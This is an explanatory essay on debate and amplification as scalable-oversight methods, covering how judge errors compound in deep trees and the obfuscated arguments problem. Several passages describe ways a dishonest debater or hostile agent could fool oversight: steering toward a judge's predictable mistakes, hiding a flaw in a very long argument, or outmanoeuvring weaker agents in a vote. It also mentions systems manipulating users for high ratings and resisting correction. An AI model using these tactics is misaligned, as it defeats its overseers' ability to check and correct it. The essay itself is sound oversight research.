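# How errors build up in deep debate trees, and what that means for questions without crisp answers

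## Debate trees, amplification trees and the place of human judgement in them

Debate and amplification, both proposed by OpenAI researchers in 2018, are methods for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. They belong to what is now called scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, whose verdict decides which one is rewarded. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. The system is then trained on the result. Both methods turn a large question into a tree of smaller ones, so that people only need to be right about the small ones. But people also get small questions wrong, and how well both methods work depends on how far those mistakes spread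 up the tree.

### Answers that people cannot judge

To train a system on a task, developers need some signal of how well it is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, distinguish tasks by where that signal comes from. In Go, the rules decide who won, and in image labelling, a person can supply the right label. But for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, no single person can take in enough to judge whether the system acted well. Developers could in principle wait for the outcome, such as economic growth some years later, but a system that gets feedback once in several years learns very slowly. So they use a proxy such as user satisfaction, and a system that optimises hard for that proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

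Human approval would have been a poor guide even in Go. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. Experts could not have trained it by approving each move, because some of its moves looked strange or wrong to them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a more current example, an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences. Parts of such a project call for human judgement, and even an expert would find the full output very hard to evaluate.

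### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two agents see a question and each give an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each agent trains to maximise its chance of winning, typically against a copy of itself. After training, the system can give its answer without running the debate.

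Debate depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, which tells the judge little because there may be a better destination. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and he would win if the debate stopped here. Alice replies that Bali is out because the passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's own confidence would be a bad stopping rule, because the judge may feel sure of Bali after Bob's first move, having forgotten about the passport, and then just as sure of Alaska after Alice's reply,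 never having heard of the expedited service.

The debate leaves out many relevant points, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and that Hawaii is warm and needs no passport from within the United States. These points, the objections to them, and the objections to those objections form a tree. The entire tree is the reason the best answer is best, but the judge sees only one path through it. The agents must also stay on that path. If Alice responded to Bob's suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska.

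A judge can learn about the rest of the tree from a single path because a debater chose that path. Bob could have attacked Alice's case anywhere. If he is a strong player, he attacks where it is weakest, and if it holds there, it would presumably have held elsewhere. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate the moves of two professionals but can see who won, and one game between strong players is some evidence about which first move was right. The inference depends on the players being strong. Beth Barnes, who studied debate with human debaters at OpenAI, said in an interview on the podcast AXRP that the transcript of one debate should convince a judge only on the assumption that the debaters played optimally everywhere else, so that the claims nobody challenged were correct.

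### Amplification

Amplification works on the same kind of tree, but from the bottom up. Christiano and colleagues start with a human expert, H, and an agent in training, X. H receives a question and asks X a subquestion that would help answer it. X answers, H asks another, and after a fixed number of subquestions H writes an answer to the original question. X then trains to produce that answer directly, without the subquestions.

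At first X answers at random, so it is no help to H. But H can answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then break slightly harder questions into easy ones, have X answer them, and combine the results. X learns to copy these answers too, and the process repeats. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an enormous team of copies of H would say, with each copy working on one small piece. Having H do all the splitting and combining would take too much human time, so a second model learns to imitate H's part and does most of this work during training.

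Their worked example compares two designs for a public transit system. The top question splits into the usefulness of each design, its total cost and its possible risks. Cost then splits into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and how to trade costs now against costs later. Some branches end in facts, like average waiting times, and others in value judgements, like which risks a city should accept. There is no outside measure of a good answer to the top question, so the standard depends entirely on how H combines the answers to the subquestions, and X is supposed to learn H's values along with the facts. Christiano and colleagues tested only well-defined tasks, like finding the distance between two points in a graph, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. They say that the results don't show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.

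### Depth, width and leaves

The vacation tree has no definite shape. Irving and colleagues also use an example whose tree can be drawn, counting prime numbers, and a small case shows the whole mechanism.

Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes among the numbers from 0 to 15. (There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.) She has to give a count for each half of the range, and says four for 0 to 7 and three for 8 to 15. Four and three make seven, so if the total is false, at least one of these counts must be false too. Bob picks the upper half. Alice splits it again, into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob picks 12 to 15. Alice claims one prime in the pair 12 and 13, and one in the pair 14 and 15. Bob picks the second pair. Alice now has to name a prime in that pair, and says 15. The judge checks, finds that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses.

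Each range in this game is a *node* of the tree. The sixteen single numbers are the *leaves*, the questions that a judge answers without splitting them further. The *width* of the tree, q, is the number of subquestions under one node, here two. Its *depth*, d, is the number of levels below the top question, here four. A full tree has q^d leaves, which here is 2^4 = 16. Splitting every range into four parts instead would cut the depth to two, but the judge would have to add up four counts at each step.

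The arrangement is attractive because the debate grows much more slowly than the tree. For all numbers up to n binary digits long, the tree has 2^n leaves, but Bob needs only n choices to get from the top to the bottom. With n = 40, the tree has about a trillion leaves, but Bob makes only forty choices before the judge checks a single number. None of those choices can hurt an honest Alice, because every path ends at a number about which she told the truth.

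### The theorem and its perfect judge

Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the judge with an algorithm H that reads some text and returns yes or no. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If H answers a question q alone, the result is H(q). If an AI system may supply supporting evidence x, the judge can handle any question for which some x makes H(q, x) yes. These questions form the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. With an opponent, Alice needs a statement x such that H(q, x, y) is yes for every reply y by Bob. Each further round adds another "some" or "every", and every fixed number of rounds corresponds to a level of the polynomial hierarchy.

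If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially with the size of the question, the game covers all of PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a modest (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is one such problem, because the computer can check the numbers one at a time and store only the running total. By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a fast judge that two debaters who play perfectly will lead to the right answer. Amplification can in theory solve the same problems, because PSPACE is also the set of problems that a recursive tree of polynomial depth can solve.

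Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, and others have since been careful with it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it only "tempting" to conclude that a human judge could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems. One difficulty is that the honest debater in the original framework may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point this out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and design protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

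The other difficulty is the judge, and for deep trees it matters more. The theorem's judge, H, is less capable than the debaters but never wrong. Irving and colleagues knew this was unrealistic. In their list of future work, they note that the theory models judges as "limited but free of error" and call for richer models. They also worried about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They took the theorem to mean that above some threshold of judge performance, only the capacity of the AI systems limits debate in practice. They left open whether people are above that threshold.

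The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used a fallible judge, a small image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because in the debate the classifier compares only two digits, though the honest side has to beat all nine possible lies. Still, debate clearly helped. Mistakes with random pixels were scattered over the digits, but successful lies in the debates were concentrated on 8 and 9, the digits this judge was most easily misled into choosing.

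### Where the person comes in

*Direct approval*, the most familiar way to use human judgement, doesn't involve a tree. A person judges the whole answer or action. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard step in training today's chatbots, works roughly this way. People rate or compare finished answers, and the system is trained towards the ones they prefer. A person given Alice's "seven" under direct approval has to judge only whether seven is right.

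Debate gives *indirect feedback*, meaning that a judgement about one part of the argument decides the reward for the whole answer. The judge rules on 15, and the answer "seven" loses. Under the rule in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, the judge should always award the entire debate to whichever side was right about the subquestion. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares this kind of feedback with judging answers alone, as a way of labelling rewards, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains with it, using a weaker model as the judge. That training used mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, so its results may not carry over to value judgements or to questions where correctness is ambiguous.

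A debate needs human judgement at its inner nodes as well as at the leaf. According to a reply to the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the judge must be able to confirm at every inner node that the answer is correct, given correct answers to the subquestions, and must never accept a wrong one. In the primes example this only takes addition, but in the vacation example someone has to decide whether a late passport really rules out Bali, and people can get that wrong too. So in a debate of depth d, the judge has to assess one leaf and the d steps that connect it to the top.

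Amplification needs more human judgement than debate, because a person, or a model imitating one, has to make a judgement at every node. In the tree of sixteen numbers, that means answering sixteen leaves and splitting and recombining fifteen ranges. The person also has to think of the subquestions, whereas in debate the AI systems find them and the person only checks. Irving and colleagues add that amplification may need a deeper tree for the same question. If a person can only compare two destinations at a time, a debate about the best one takes two moves, while an amplification tree needs a number of levels that grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations. Greater depth also lowers accuracy, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, where accuracy was slightly lower one level up because a correct answer there required several correct answers below.

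Mistakes matter even at leaves that a debate never visits. Irving, writing in 2025 about work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the formal picture as a large computation, typically a recursive tree, that can query a *human oracle*, a source of human answers. Running all of it would give a safe answer but take too many steps, and debate is a way to skip most of them. A mistake at an unvisited leaf is still part of this tree, and a debater who can predict it has a reason to steer there, much as the liars in the digit experiment steered towards 8 and 9.

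Smaller questions are easier, so each judgement in a tree should be wrong less often than a judgement of the whole answer. But a deep tree contains many judgements, and under indirect feedback a single one may decide the final result. If each judgement is sometimes wrong, how reliable is the result at the top?

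## How random errors grow or shrink from level to level

Whether random errors grow or shrink from level to level depends on the rule that combines the subanswers. For two trees with the same depth and the same leaf error rate, ε, one rule can make the top answer almost always wrong, while another can make it almost always right. The arithmetic below covers random errors, which would probably not recur if another equally good judge answered the same question. It doesn't cover systematic errors, which most judges share.

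### Three ways to combine subanswers

Suppose the top answer is right only if every leaf is right, each leaf is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and nobody makes a mistake in combining them. With n leaves, the top answer is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1%, a binary tree of depth 5, which has 32 leaves, gives a wrong top answer about 27.5% of the time. At depth 10, with 1,024 leaves, the top answer is wrong nearly 100% of the time. To keep the error at the top below 10% at that depth, the judges would have to get no more than about one leaf in ten thousand wrong.

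Counting primes by amplification comes close to this case, because a mistake about one number makes the total wrong unless a second mistake cancels it. A claim of the form "every part of this holds" fits the formula only when the claim is true. The judge rejects a true claim with 32 parts more than a quarter of the time. If 31 of the 32 parts hold and one doesn't, the judge accepts the claim only by getting the bad part wrong and all the others right, which happens about 0.7% of the time.

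Independent mistakes produce a higher error than clustered ones. When mistakes cluster, say because a judge was tired one afternoon, more trees have none. At worst, when no two mistakes ever fall in the same tree, the error is n times ε, or 32% at depth 5.

Now suppose that three judges, each with error rate ε, answer the same yes-or-no question independently, and the majority answer goes up to the next level. This answer is wrong if exactly two judges err, which has probability 3ε²(1 − ε), or if all three do, which has probability ε³, for a total of 3ε² − 2ε³. An error rate of 10% falls to 2.8% after one vote, to 0.23% after a vote among three such majority answers, and to 0.0016% one level higher. Here, depth makes the answer more reliable, provided that ε is below one half and the votes are counted correctly.

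But these levels only repeat the question, so they don't make a hard question any easier. A tree can alternate between splitting and voting. If a node needs two subanswers to be right, an error rate p grows to about 2p, and a vote among three separate attempts then reduces it to about 3(2p)², or 12p². Starting from 1%, the error rises to 2% and then falls to 0.12%. However, each node now needs six subanswers instead of two. At depth 5 that means 7,776 leaves instead of 32, and at depth 10 about 60 million instead of 1,024.

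A debate follows only one path through the tree. Suppose that at each level there is a chance e that a wrong turn by a debater or a wrong verdict by the judge reverses the result, and that these reversals are independent. A second reversal undoes the first, so the result is right when the number of reversals is even. If the result is right with probability 1/2 + m before a level, it is right with probability 1/2 + m(1 − 2e) after it. The margin m starts at 1/2, so after d levels the result is right with probability 1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2e)^d. With e at 10%, that is about 66% at depth 5 and 55% at depth 10, which is close to chance. If later mistakes could never repair earlier ones, the result would be right only if there were no mistakes at all. The probability of that is (1 − e)^d, or about 59% at depth 5 and 35% at depth 10.

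With e at 1%, though, the result is right 91% of the time at depth 10, where a tree that needs every leaf to be correct almost always fails. The forty-level debate about primes, which has a trillion leaves, would still reach the right result 72% of the time.

| Chance of a wrong top answer | 1% error, depth 5 | 1% error, depth 10 | 10% error, depth 5 | 10% error, depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every leaf must be right, two branches per node | 27.5% | nearly 100% | 97% | nearly 100% |
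| Majority of three at every node, faultless counting | under one in a billion | under one in a billion | under one in a billion | under one in a billion |
| One path, the error rate applying to each level | 4.8% | 9.1% | 34% | 45% |

The formula for one path assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally likely. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, allows different rates, where a is the chance of turning a no into a yes and b is the chance of turning a yes into a no. The influence of the original answer is then multiplied by 1 − a − b at each step. With a at 15% and b at 5%, this factor is 0.8, the same as for 10% each way. But a very long chain with those rates ends in "yes" three times out of four whether or not the claim at the bottom is true, because the judge is biased towards yes.

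### When the combining step errs too

The majority rule does so well in the table because the counting never fails. The mathematician John von Neumann dropped that assumption in 1952, when he studied whether a machine built from unreliable parts could compute reliably. His model uses *noisy gates*, components that take a few yes-or-no inputs, compute an output, and then flip it with a fixed probability, independently of all the other gates. In *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (2003), Evans and Schulman work out how much noise such a machine can tolerate.

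Let g be the chance that the gate flips its output, and p the chance that each of its three inputs is wrong. The output of a majority gate is wrong if most inputs are wrong and the gate works, or if most are right and the gate fails. The recursion that Evans and Schulman give for this simplifies to

g + (1 − 2g)(3p² − 2p³).

Feeding the result back in as the new p gives the error one level up. The output can never be more reliable than the gate, so errors no longer shrink towards zero but settle at a floor. This floor is about 1.03% for a gate that fails 1% of the time, 5.9% for one that fails 5% of the time, 15% for 10%, and 31% for 15%. Sun shows that with the 10% gate, voting helps only if the inputs are wrong between about 15% and 50% of the time. If the inputs are more reliable than that, voting makes the result worse. For example, three answers that are each 98% reliable produce a result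 that is about 90% reliable.

At g = 1/6 the floor reaches one half, and voting stops helping. When inputs are only slightly better than chance, a majority of three multiplies their margin over chance by 3/2, and the noise multiplies it by 1 − 2g. The margin grows only if (3/2)(1 − 2g) is above 1, which requires g to be below 1/6. With g at 20%, even perfect inputs give an error of 20% after one level, 26% after two and 30% after three, and the error keeps climbing towards 50%.

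A cleverer arrangement of the gates doesn't get around this. Von Neumann alternated levels that compute with levels that vote, and could prove only that three-input majority gates work when they fail less than 0.73% of the time. Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that 1/6 is the exact limit for any three-input gates arranged in a tree. Evans and Schulman extended the result to every odd number of inputs. By their formula, the limit is about 23% for five inputs and 27% for seven, and it approaches one half as the number grows. For two inputs the limit is about 8.9%. In these theorems, a reliable circuit only has to give the right answer with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed amount, whatever the input to the circuit.

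The proof uses the fact that each gate has a limited number of inputs, so if an answer depends on many leaves, information from at least one leaf must pass through many gates. When noise is above the limit, no gate can restore as much of that information as its own noise destroys, so the answer at the top gets closer to a coin toss as the number of relevant leaves grows.

In an amplification tree, the person who combines the subanswers corresponds to the gate. If this person draws the wrong conclusion from correct subanswers one time in ten, the error one level up is 10% even when every leaf is correct. More time or help with combining would reduce that error, but more leaf judges wouldn't. The comparison is rough, because a gate fails equally often on every input and receives only yes or no, while a person can read the reasons behind three answers and notice that one is careless. A program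 can also count yes-or-no votes almost without error, so the limit matters most where combining takes judgement, such as weighing a city's construction costs against its risks.

### Why looking further ahead can hurt

Debate trees are game trees, like the ones that game-playing programs search. A program that can't search a game to the end looks a few moves ahead, estimates how good each position there is, and passes the estimates back up by a rule called *minimax*, which takes the highest value where the program is to move and the lowest where the opponent is. Searching deeper gave better moves in chess, as researchers had expected it to do in general. But Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, described an infinite class of trees in which searching deeper makes the decision more and more random.

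Nau's second example was a game that Judea Pearl had devised to study the efficiency of search, not pathology. Each square of a board gets a 1 or a 0 at random. The players take turns cutting the board in half, one vertically and the other horizontally, and throwing one half away, until a single square is left and decides who wins. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, used the number of 1s on the remaining board to estimate how good a position was. With seven or fewer moves left, looking further ahead tended to help. In longer games, it more and more often lowered the chance of a correct move, unless the search came close to the end. This happened even though deeper searches used better estimates, since the estimate became far more accurate towards the end of the game.

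In minimax, the effect of an error depends on whose turn it is. When the opponent moves, a position is won for the program only if every reply leaves it won, so with two replies the chance of missing a win nearly doubles. When the program moves, one winning move is enough, so a single wrong estimate can make a lost position look won. If the errors are independent, they can grow enough on the way up the tree to outweigh the benefit of better estimates at the bottom.

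If the debaters play perfectly and can predict every verdict, minimax applied to the judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones, determines the winner. If the judge's errors are truly random, the debaters can't choose their moves to exploit or avoid them, so the formula for a single path is the better guide.

The effect is also far from universal. In the same paper, Nau constructed a closely related game in which it didn't occur. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues later compared the proposed causes in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010). According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), they found the effect strongest where each position allows many moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the estimate can take only a few distinct values. It wasn't widespread in real games, though they found it in some subgames of chess and in variations of the board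 game Kalah.

Whether deeper search makes play worse can also depend on where in the tree the wins are. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran one game-playing program with two estimates. Deeper search made play worse with the estimate that recognised wins only at the very bottom of the tree, but not with the one that recognised them at various levels. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* cites a matching theoretical result, that the effect disappears if each node has a high enough chance of ending the game. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, attributes the effect to earlier models of error and removes it by modelling the estimate's errors more realistically. But Wilson, Parker and Nau argue in *Error Minimizing Minimax* that a game without the effect overall can still have parts where it occurs.

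By these criteria, debates seem to have some features that make errors grow and others that make them shrink. They allow many replies, and a verdict with two values is the coarsest possible estimate. But neighbouring subquestions often share most of their facts, and branches end at different depths because a debater can resign as soon as a point is clear.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano dealt with the same problem for amplification. Suppose a decision draws on ten smaller ones, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and any bad one makes the combined decision bad. The combined decision is then bad almost 10% of the time. It may be far more capable than any of its parts, but it is much less reliable. After several rounds, the failure rate can come close to 100% even if it began extremely small.

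His proposed remedy, *reliability amplification*, builds a more reliable agent out of several copies of a less reliable one. He models an agent as a random draw that is well-meaning with probability 1 − ε and hostile with probability ε. Three agents drawn this way talk to each other, and each proposes an action. Each agent then approves as many of the three proposals as it likes, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

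The probability that two or more of the three agents are hostile is about 3ε², and in that case the group fails. The probability that exactly one is hostile is about 3ε, and any improvement depends on how the group handles this case. If it picked a proposal at random, it would pick the hostile one a third of the time, and the failure rate would be back at about ε. To do better, the two good agents have to recognise each other, or recognise good actions, more reliably than chance. If they always succeed, the failure rate falls from ε to the order of ε². If they succeed only somewhat more often than chance, it falls by some constant factor, and the group has to repeat the procedure to get a large improvement.

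Whether this offsets the errors that amplification adds depends on the initial error rate. The decision with ten parts shows this when a vote of three follows it, assuming that the good agents always recognise each other. If the parts fail 0.1% of the time, the combination fails about 1% of the time, and the vote reduces this to 0.03%. If the parts fail 1% of the time, the combination fails almost 10% of the time, and the vote only reduces this to about 2.6%, which is worse than at the start. Repeating the cycle lowers the error rate further in the first case and raises it further in the second. The vote also takes up agents' time, which loses some of the capability that the ten parts provided. Christiano thought it plausible but not certain that the two steps together could increase both capability and reliability.

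Christiano's scheme differs from plain majority voting because the agents don't answer yes or no. Many actions may be acceptable, and good agents may each propose a different one. He gives the example of an agent that picks at random among a hundred answers, 99 of them good. If copies with good answers can't agree on one, the failure rate may never fall below 1%, however many copies the group has. Tasks with several steps make this harder. Three agents may have three sound plans, but once the group takes the first step of one plan, only the agent that made it knows how to continue. If that agent fails, the others can't take over unless they have first worked out a shared plan that any of them could carry on.

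The agents also need to be about equally capable. A hostile agent that is much cleverer than the other two can get the group to choose whichever of their proposals has a flaw that neither of them sees. At least one of the three is hostile about 3ε of the time, so a group vulnerable to this could be less safe than a single agent. Each agent also has to criticise the other proposals as well as make its own, so it has less time to think about the action.

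Another objection is to the assumption that the agent rarely fails on any given question. If it fails on one question 60% of the time, a majority vote of three fails 65% of the time, and a vote among three such majorities fails about 72% of the time. So redundancy makes the answers worse on questions where the agent is usually wrong. A commenter who raised this objection suggested that Christiano meant a different failure, in which the agent becomes unwilling to accept correction, whatever the question. But then it is unclear what triggers the failure. If certain questions trigger it, some of them may do so nearly every time. Christiano left such questions to a separate proposal, which he called security amplification.

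### Errors added by imitation

Amplification also has a source of error unrelated to how people judge. The system in training, X, never copies the answers of the human, H, exactly, and its errors go into the subanswers of the next round.

Suppose that X copies an answer wrongly 0.1% of the time, that every question splits into two, and that everything else is perfect. After five rounds, an answer depends on 31 copied answers, including the final one, and is wrong about 3% of the time. After ten rounds, it depends on 1,023 and is wrong about 64% of the time. If a faultless vote among three independent attempts came before each round of training, the error would stay close to 0.1%. It couldn't go lower, because X copies the answer after the vote, so errors in training set a floor just as errors in the noisy gate did.

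The second model, which learns to imitate H's splitting and combining, adds its own mistakes to that step and so raises g. A vote helps against copying errors only if the attempts err independently, and three runs of one trained model may not. Anything the model learned wrongly can affect all three runs, which makes the error systematic rather than random.

### Two error bounds for a review in rounds

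*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out how errors accumulate when a fallible person checks a claim made by a single language model. The person asks for one detail at a time and checks it, rejecting the claim after one failed check and accepting it after enough passed checks. The rounds all test the same fixed claim, so they are not levels of a tree, but their probabilities multiply in a similar way.

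Let f be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, c the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly, and a the lowest chance that the model gives an adequate answer when the claim is true. A false claim fails a round if the person performs the check correctly and the check catches the problem. This has a probability of at least c(1 − f), so a false claim passes with a probability of at most 1 − c(1 − f). A true claim passes if the model answers adequately and the person checks the answer correctly, which has a probability of at least ac. Multiplying these bounds over the rounds gives an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim and a lower limit on the chance of accepting a true one. The rounds don't need to be independent, because f, c and a have to hold whatever happened in earlier rounds.

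The stopping rule uses the same numbers. An evidence score starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by 1 − c(1 − f). For a false claim, the expected score never rises above 1, whatever the model answers. A person who accepts claims when their score reaches 20 will therefore accept at most 5% of false claims.

Both products fall as the review gets longer, so a false claim is less likely to survive, but so is a true one. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a correctly executed check passes a false claim at most 20% of the time and the model always answers adequately. The person's reliability starts at 98.5% and drops by 0.1 percentage points each round. To accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones, the review needs between 2 and 11 rounds. With more than 11, the person's mistakes could cause too many true claims to be rejected.

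Sometimes no number of rounds is both large enough to catch a flaw reliably and small enough to avoid mistakes in checking. In one of their examples, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks one randomly chosen requirement in each round. If only one of 200 requirements fails, each check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it, so it takes about 600 checks to bring the risk of accepting the schedule below 5%. An organiser who makes a mistake in 1% of checks would complete all 600 correctly only about 0.2% of the time, so there would be almost no guarantee that a correct schedule is accepted.

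In another case, several small checks do better than one big one. The claim is that a certain matrix is the product of two others. The person can multiply the matrices directly, or use Freivalds' check, which multiplies both sides by a random vector and compares the results. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time. With the same total effort, direct multiplication accepts a false claim at most 6.2% of the time and a true claim at least 94% of the time. Five of the quick checks accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and a true claim at least 91% of the time. If the targets are at most 5% for false claims and at least 90% for true ones, only the five checks qualify.

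That result depends on how hard each procedure is for a person, which Zhang and colleagues assumed. If the direct multiplication were half as hard as they assumed, it would also meet both targets. Their simulations used a language model in place of the person, so they provide no estimate of how often people do such checks correctly.

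## Arguments with an error that nobody can locate

A debate can skip most of its tree because the debater who attacks a false claim picks the branch with the error. Under the rules that Irving and colleagues propose, a debater can win by showing one flaw in one argument, no matter how many arguments the opponent has made. In debating competitions, by contrast, judges penalise speakers who leave an opponent's argument unanswered.

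In the game about primes, Bob found the flaw because he knew which numbers were prime. If he had known only that Alice's total was wrong, he would have had to guess which half to attack at every level. In the tree with a trillion leaves, if only one leaf were false, his forty guesses would reach it about once in a trillion debates. In all the others, the judge would correctly rule that the leaf was true and award the debate to Alice.

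So a debate can give the wrong answer even if the judge's leaf error rate is zero, and more careful judges wouldn't help. The theorem of Irving and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that debaters, unlike real ones, have unlimited computing power and can always work out where to attack.

### A false argument and a true one that look alike

Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update* (2020). An obfuscated argument is one that both debaters know is flawed, though neither can say which step is wrong. A few bad steps make it invalid, but it has so many steps that an unguided search would probably miss them. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

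A judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because some true arguments also have a great many steps and would be ruined by a few mistakes anywhere. A dishonest debater can claim that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, without being able to say where. Whether the argument is true or false, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who thinks a flaw is unlikely enough to trust it, and another who doesn't. Any step the judge checks is always right in the true argument and almost always right in the false one.

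Suppose both arguments have 1,000 steps, and exactly one step of the false argument is wrong. A judge who checks 20 random steps of the false argument will find the wrong one 2% of the time. The other 98% of the time, all 20 steps will be right, as they would be in the true argument. If the judge initially thought an argument had a 50% chance of being true, 20 passed checks should raise this to only 50.5%.

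As in the conference schedule example, the judge's own mistakes can hide a difference this small. With a leaf error rate of 1%, a judge who checks 20 steps will reject at least one of them 18% of the time if the argument is true and 20% of the time if it is false.

Amplification has a similar problem. In a reply to a reader, Barnes said it arises when a decomposition includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. The tree then gives a wrong answer, and people can't always distinguish this tree from one that gives a right answer without unpacking the whole tree.

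### A number with factors that nobody can find

The standard example is that a computer can show a number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. By Fermat's little theorem, if 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, which refines this idea, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody knows a similarly fast way to factor such numbers, and RSA encryption relies on that.

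Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, is prime. She argues that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. A primality test shows Bob that the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of these statements is false. But he has to choose one to attack, and if he could reliably choose correctly, he could factor the number. The smaller factor has at most 1,024 binary digits, so about a thousand correct choices would identify it. If he guesses, the debate will almost certainly end at a small interval that contains no factor, and Alice will win. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the same game with any fixed number of intervals at each level.

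Bob can also argue that a certain lemma is true, and that it implies the test is always right when it calls a number composite. Alice can answer him as he answered her, by saying that one of his steps must be wrong though she doesn't know which. All of Bob's steps are right, but so are nearly all of Alice's, so a judge who follows a single path through each argument will probably find no mistake in either.

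Barnes and Christiano don't think that this example would defeat debate. A proof that the test works is fairly short, and as Barnes said on AXRP, a mistake in it would be much easier to find than the factors. Bob could probably convince a judge of this, and the judge could then hold Alice's failure to show a mistake against her without holding Bob's failure to name a factor against him. In less clear-cut cases, the judge may have no such clue. Barnes and Christiano point out that people have believed wrong proofs for years before anyone noticed the error.

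*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) works out how much work the problem adds. Suppose an AI system's argument has 1,000 steps, each of which expands into another 1,000 steps that a person can check. The complete expansion would have a million steps. In a debate, Alice writes out the first thousand, Bob picks one, and Alice expands only that one, so the total is 2,000. But if Bob doesn't know which step is wrong, Alice has to expand all of them, and the total is back to a million. With more levels, the difference is much greater. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore treats obfuscated arguments as the main reason why a debate might not give the same result as the full computation it stands for.

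### Human debates about physics

The problem had already come up in debates between people. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had human experts play the part of capable AI systems. In these debates, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*, one debater honestly defended the right answer to a question, another defended a clearly worse answer, and a judge who knew less about the subject had to choose between them. The team settled on questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most 10 minutes on a debate.

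The early debates were exchanges of free text. The online workers who judged them tended to rush, but the debates were unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on each and could interact with the debaters. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and drew attention away from their weak points. The team then gave the debates a tree structure. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four short claims and objected to parts of the other's argument. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and the verdict on the last round decided the whole debate. This structure helped with some of the problems, and a form of cross-examination made it harder to exploit ambiguous wording. The team still had no answer to arguments that were too big for either debater to understand.

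Barnes ran into an argument like this while playing both sides of a debate about whether one of two pipes would squirt water further. She was sure that without friction they had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, that the pressure in a fluid is lower where the fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

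A judge might well have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. The team didn't want to depend on that, because the judge would then have been comparing the overall strength of two large arguments, and debate was meant to let the judge decide about one very small claim instead.

For the later debates, in 2020, the team chose judges who answered all five questions of a critical reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. The team wanted judges who were attentive but couldn't solve the problems alone. The debaters knew more physics than the judges and had thought about the problems for longer.

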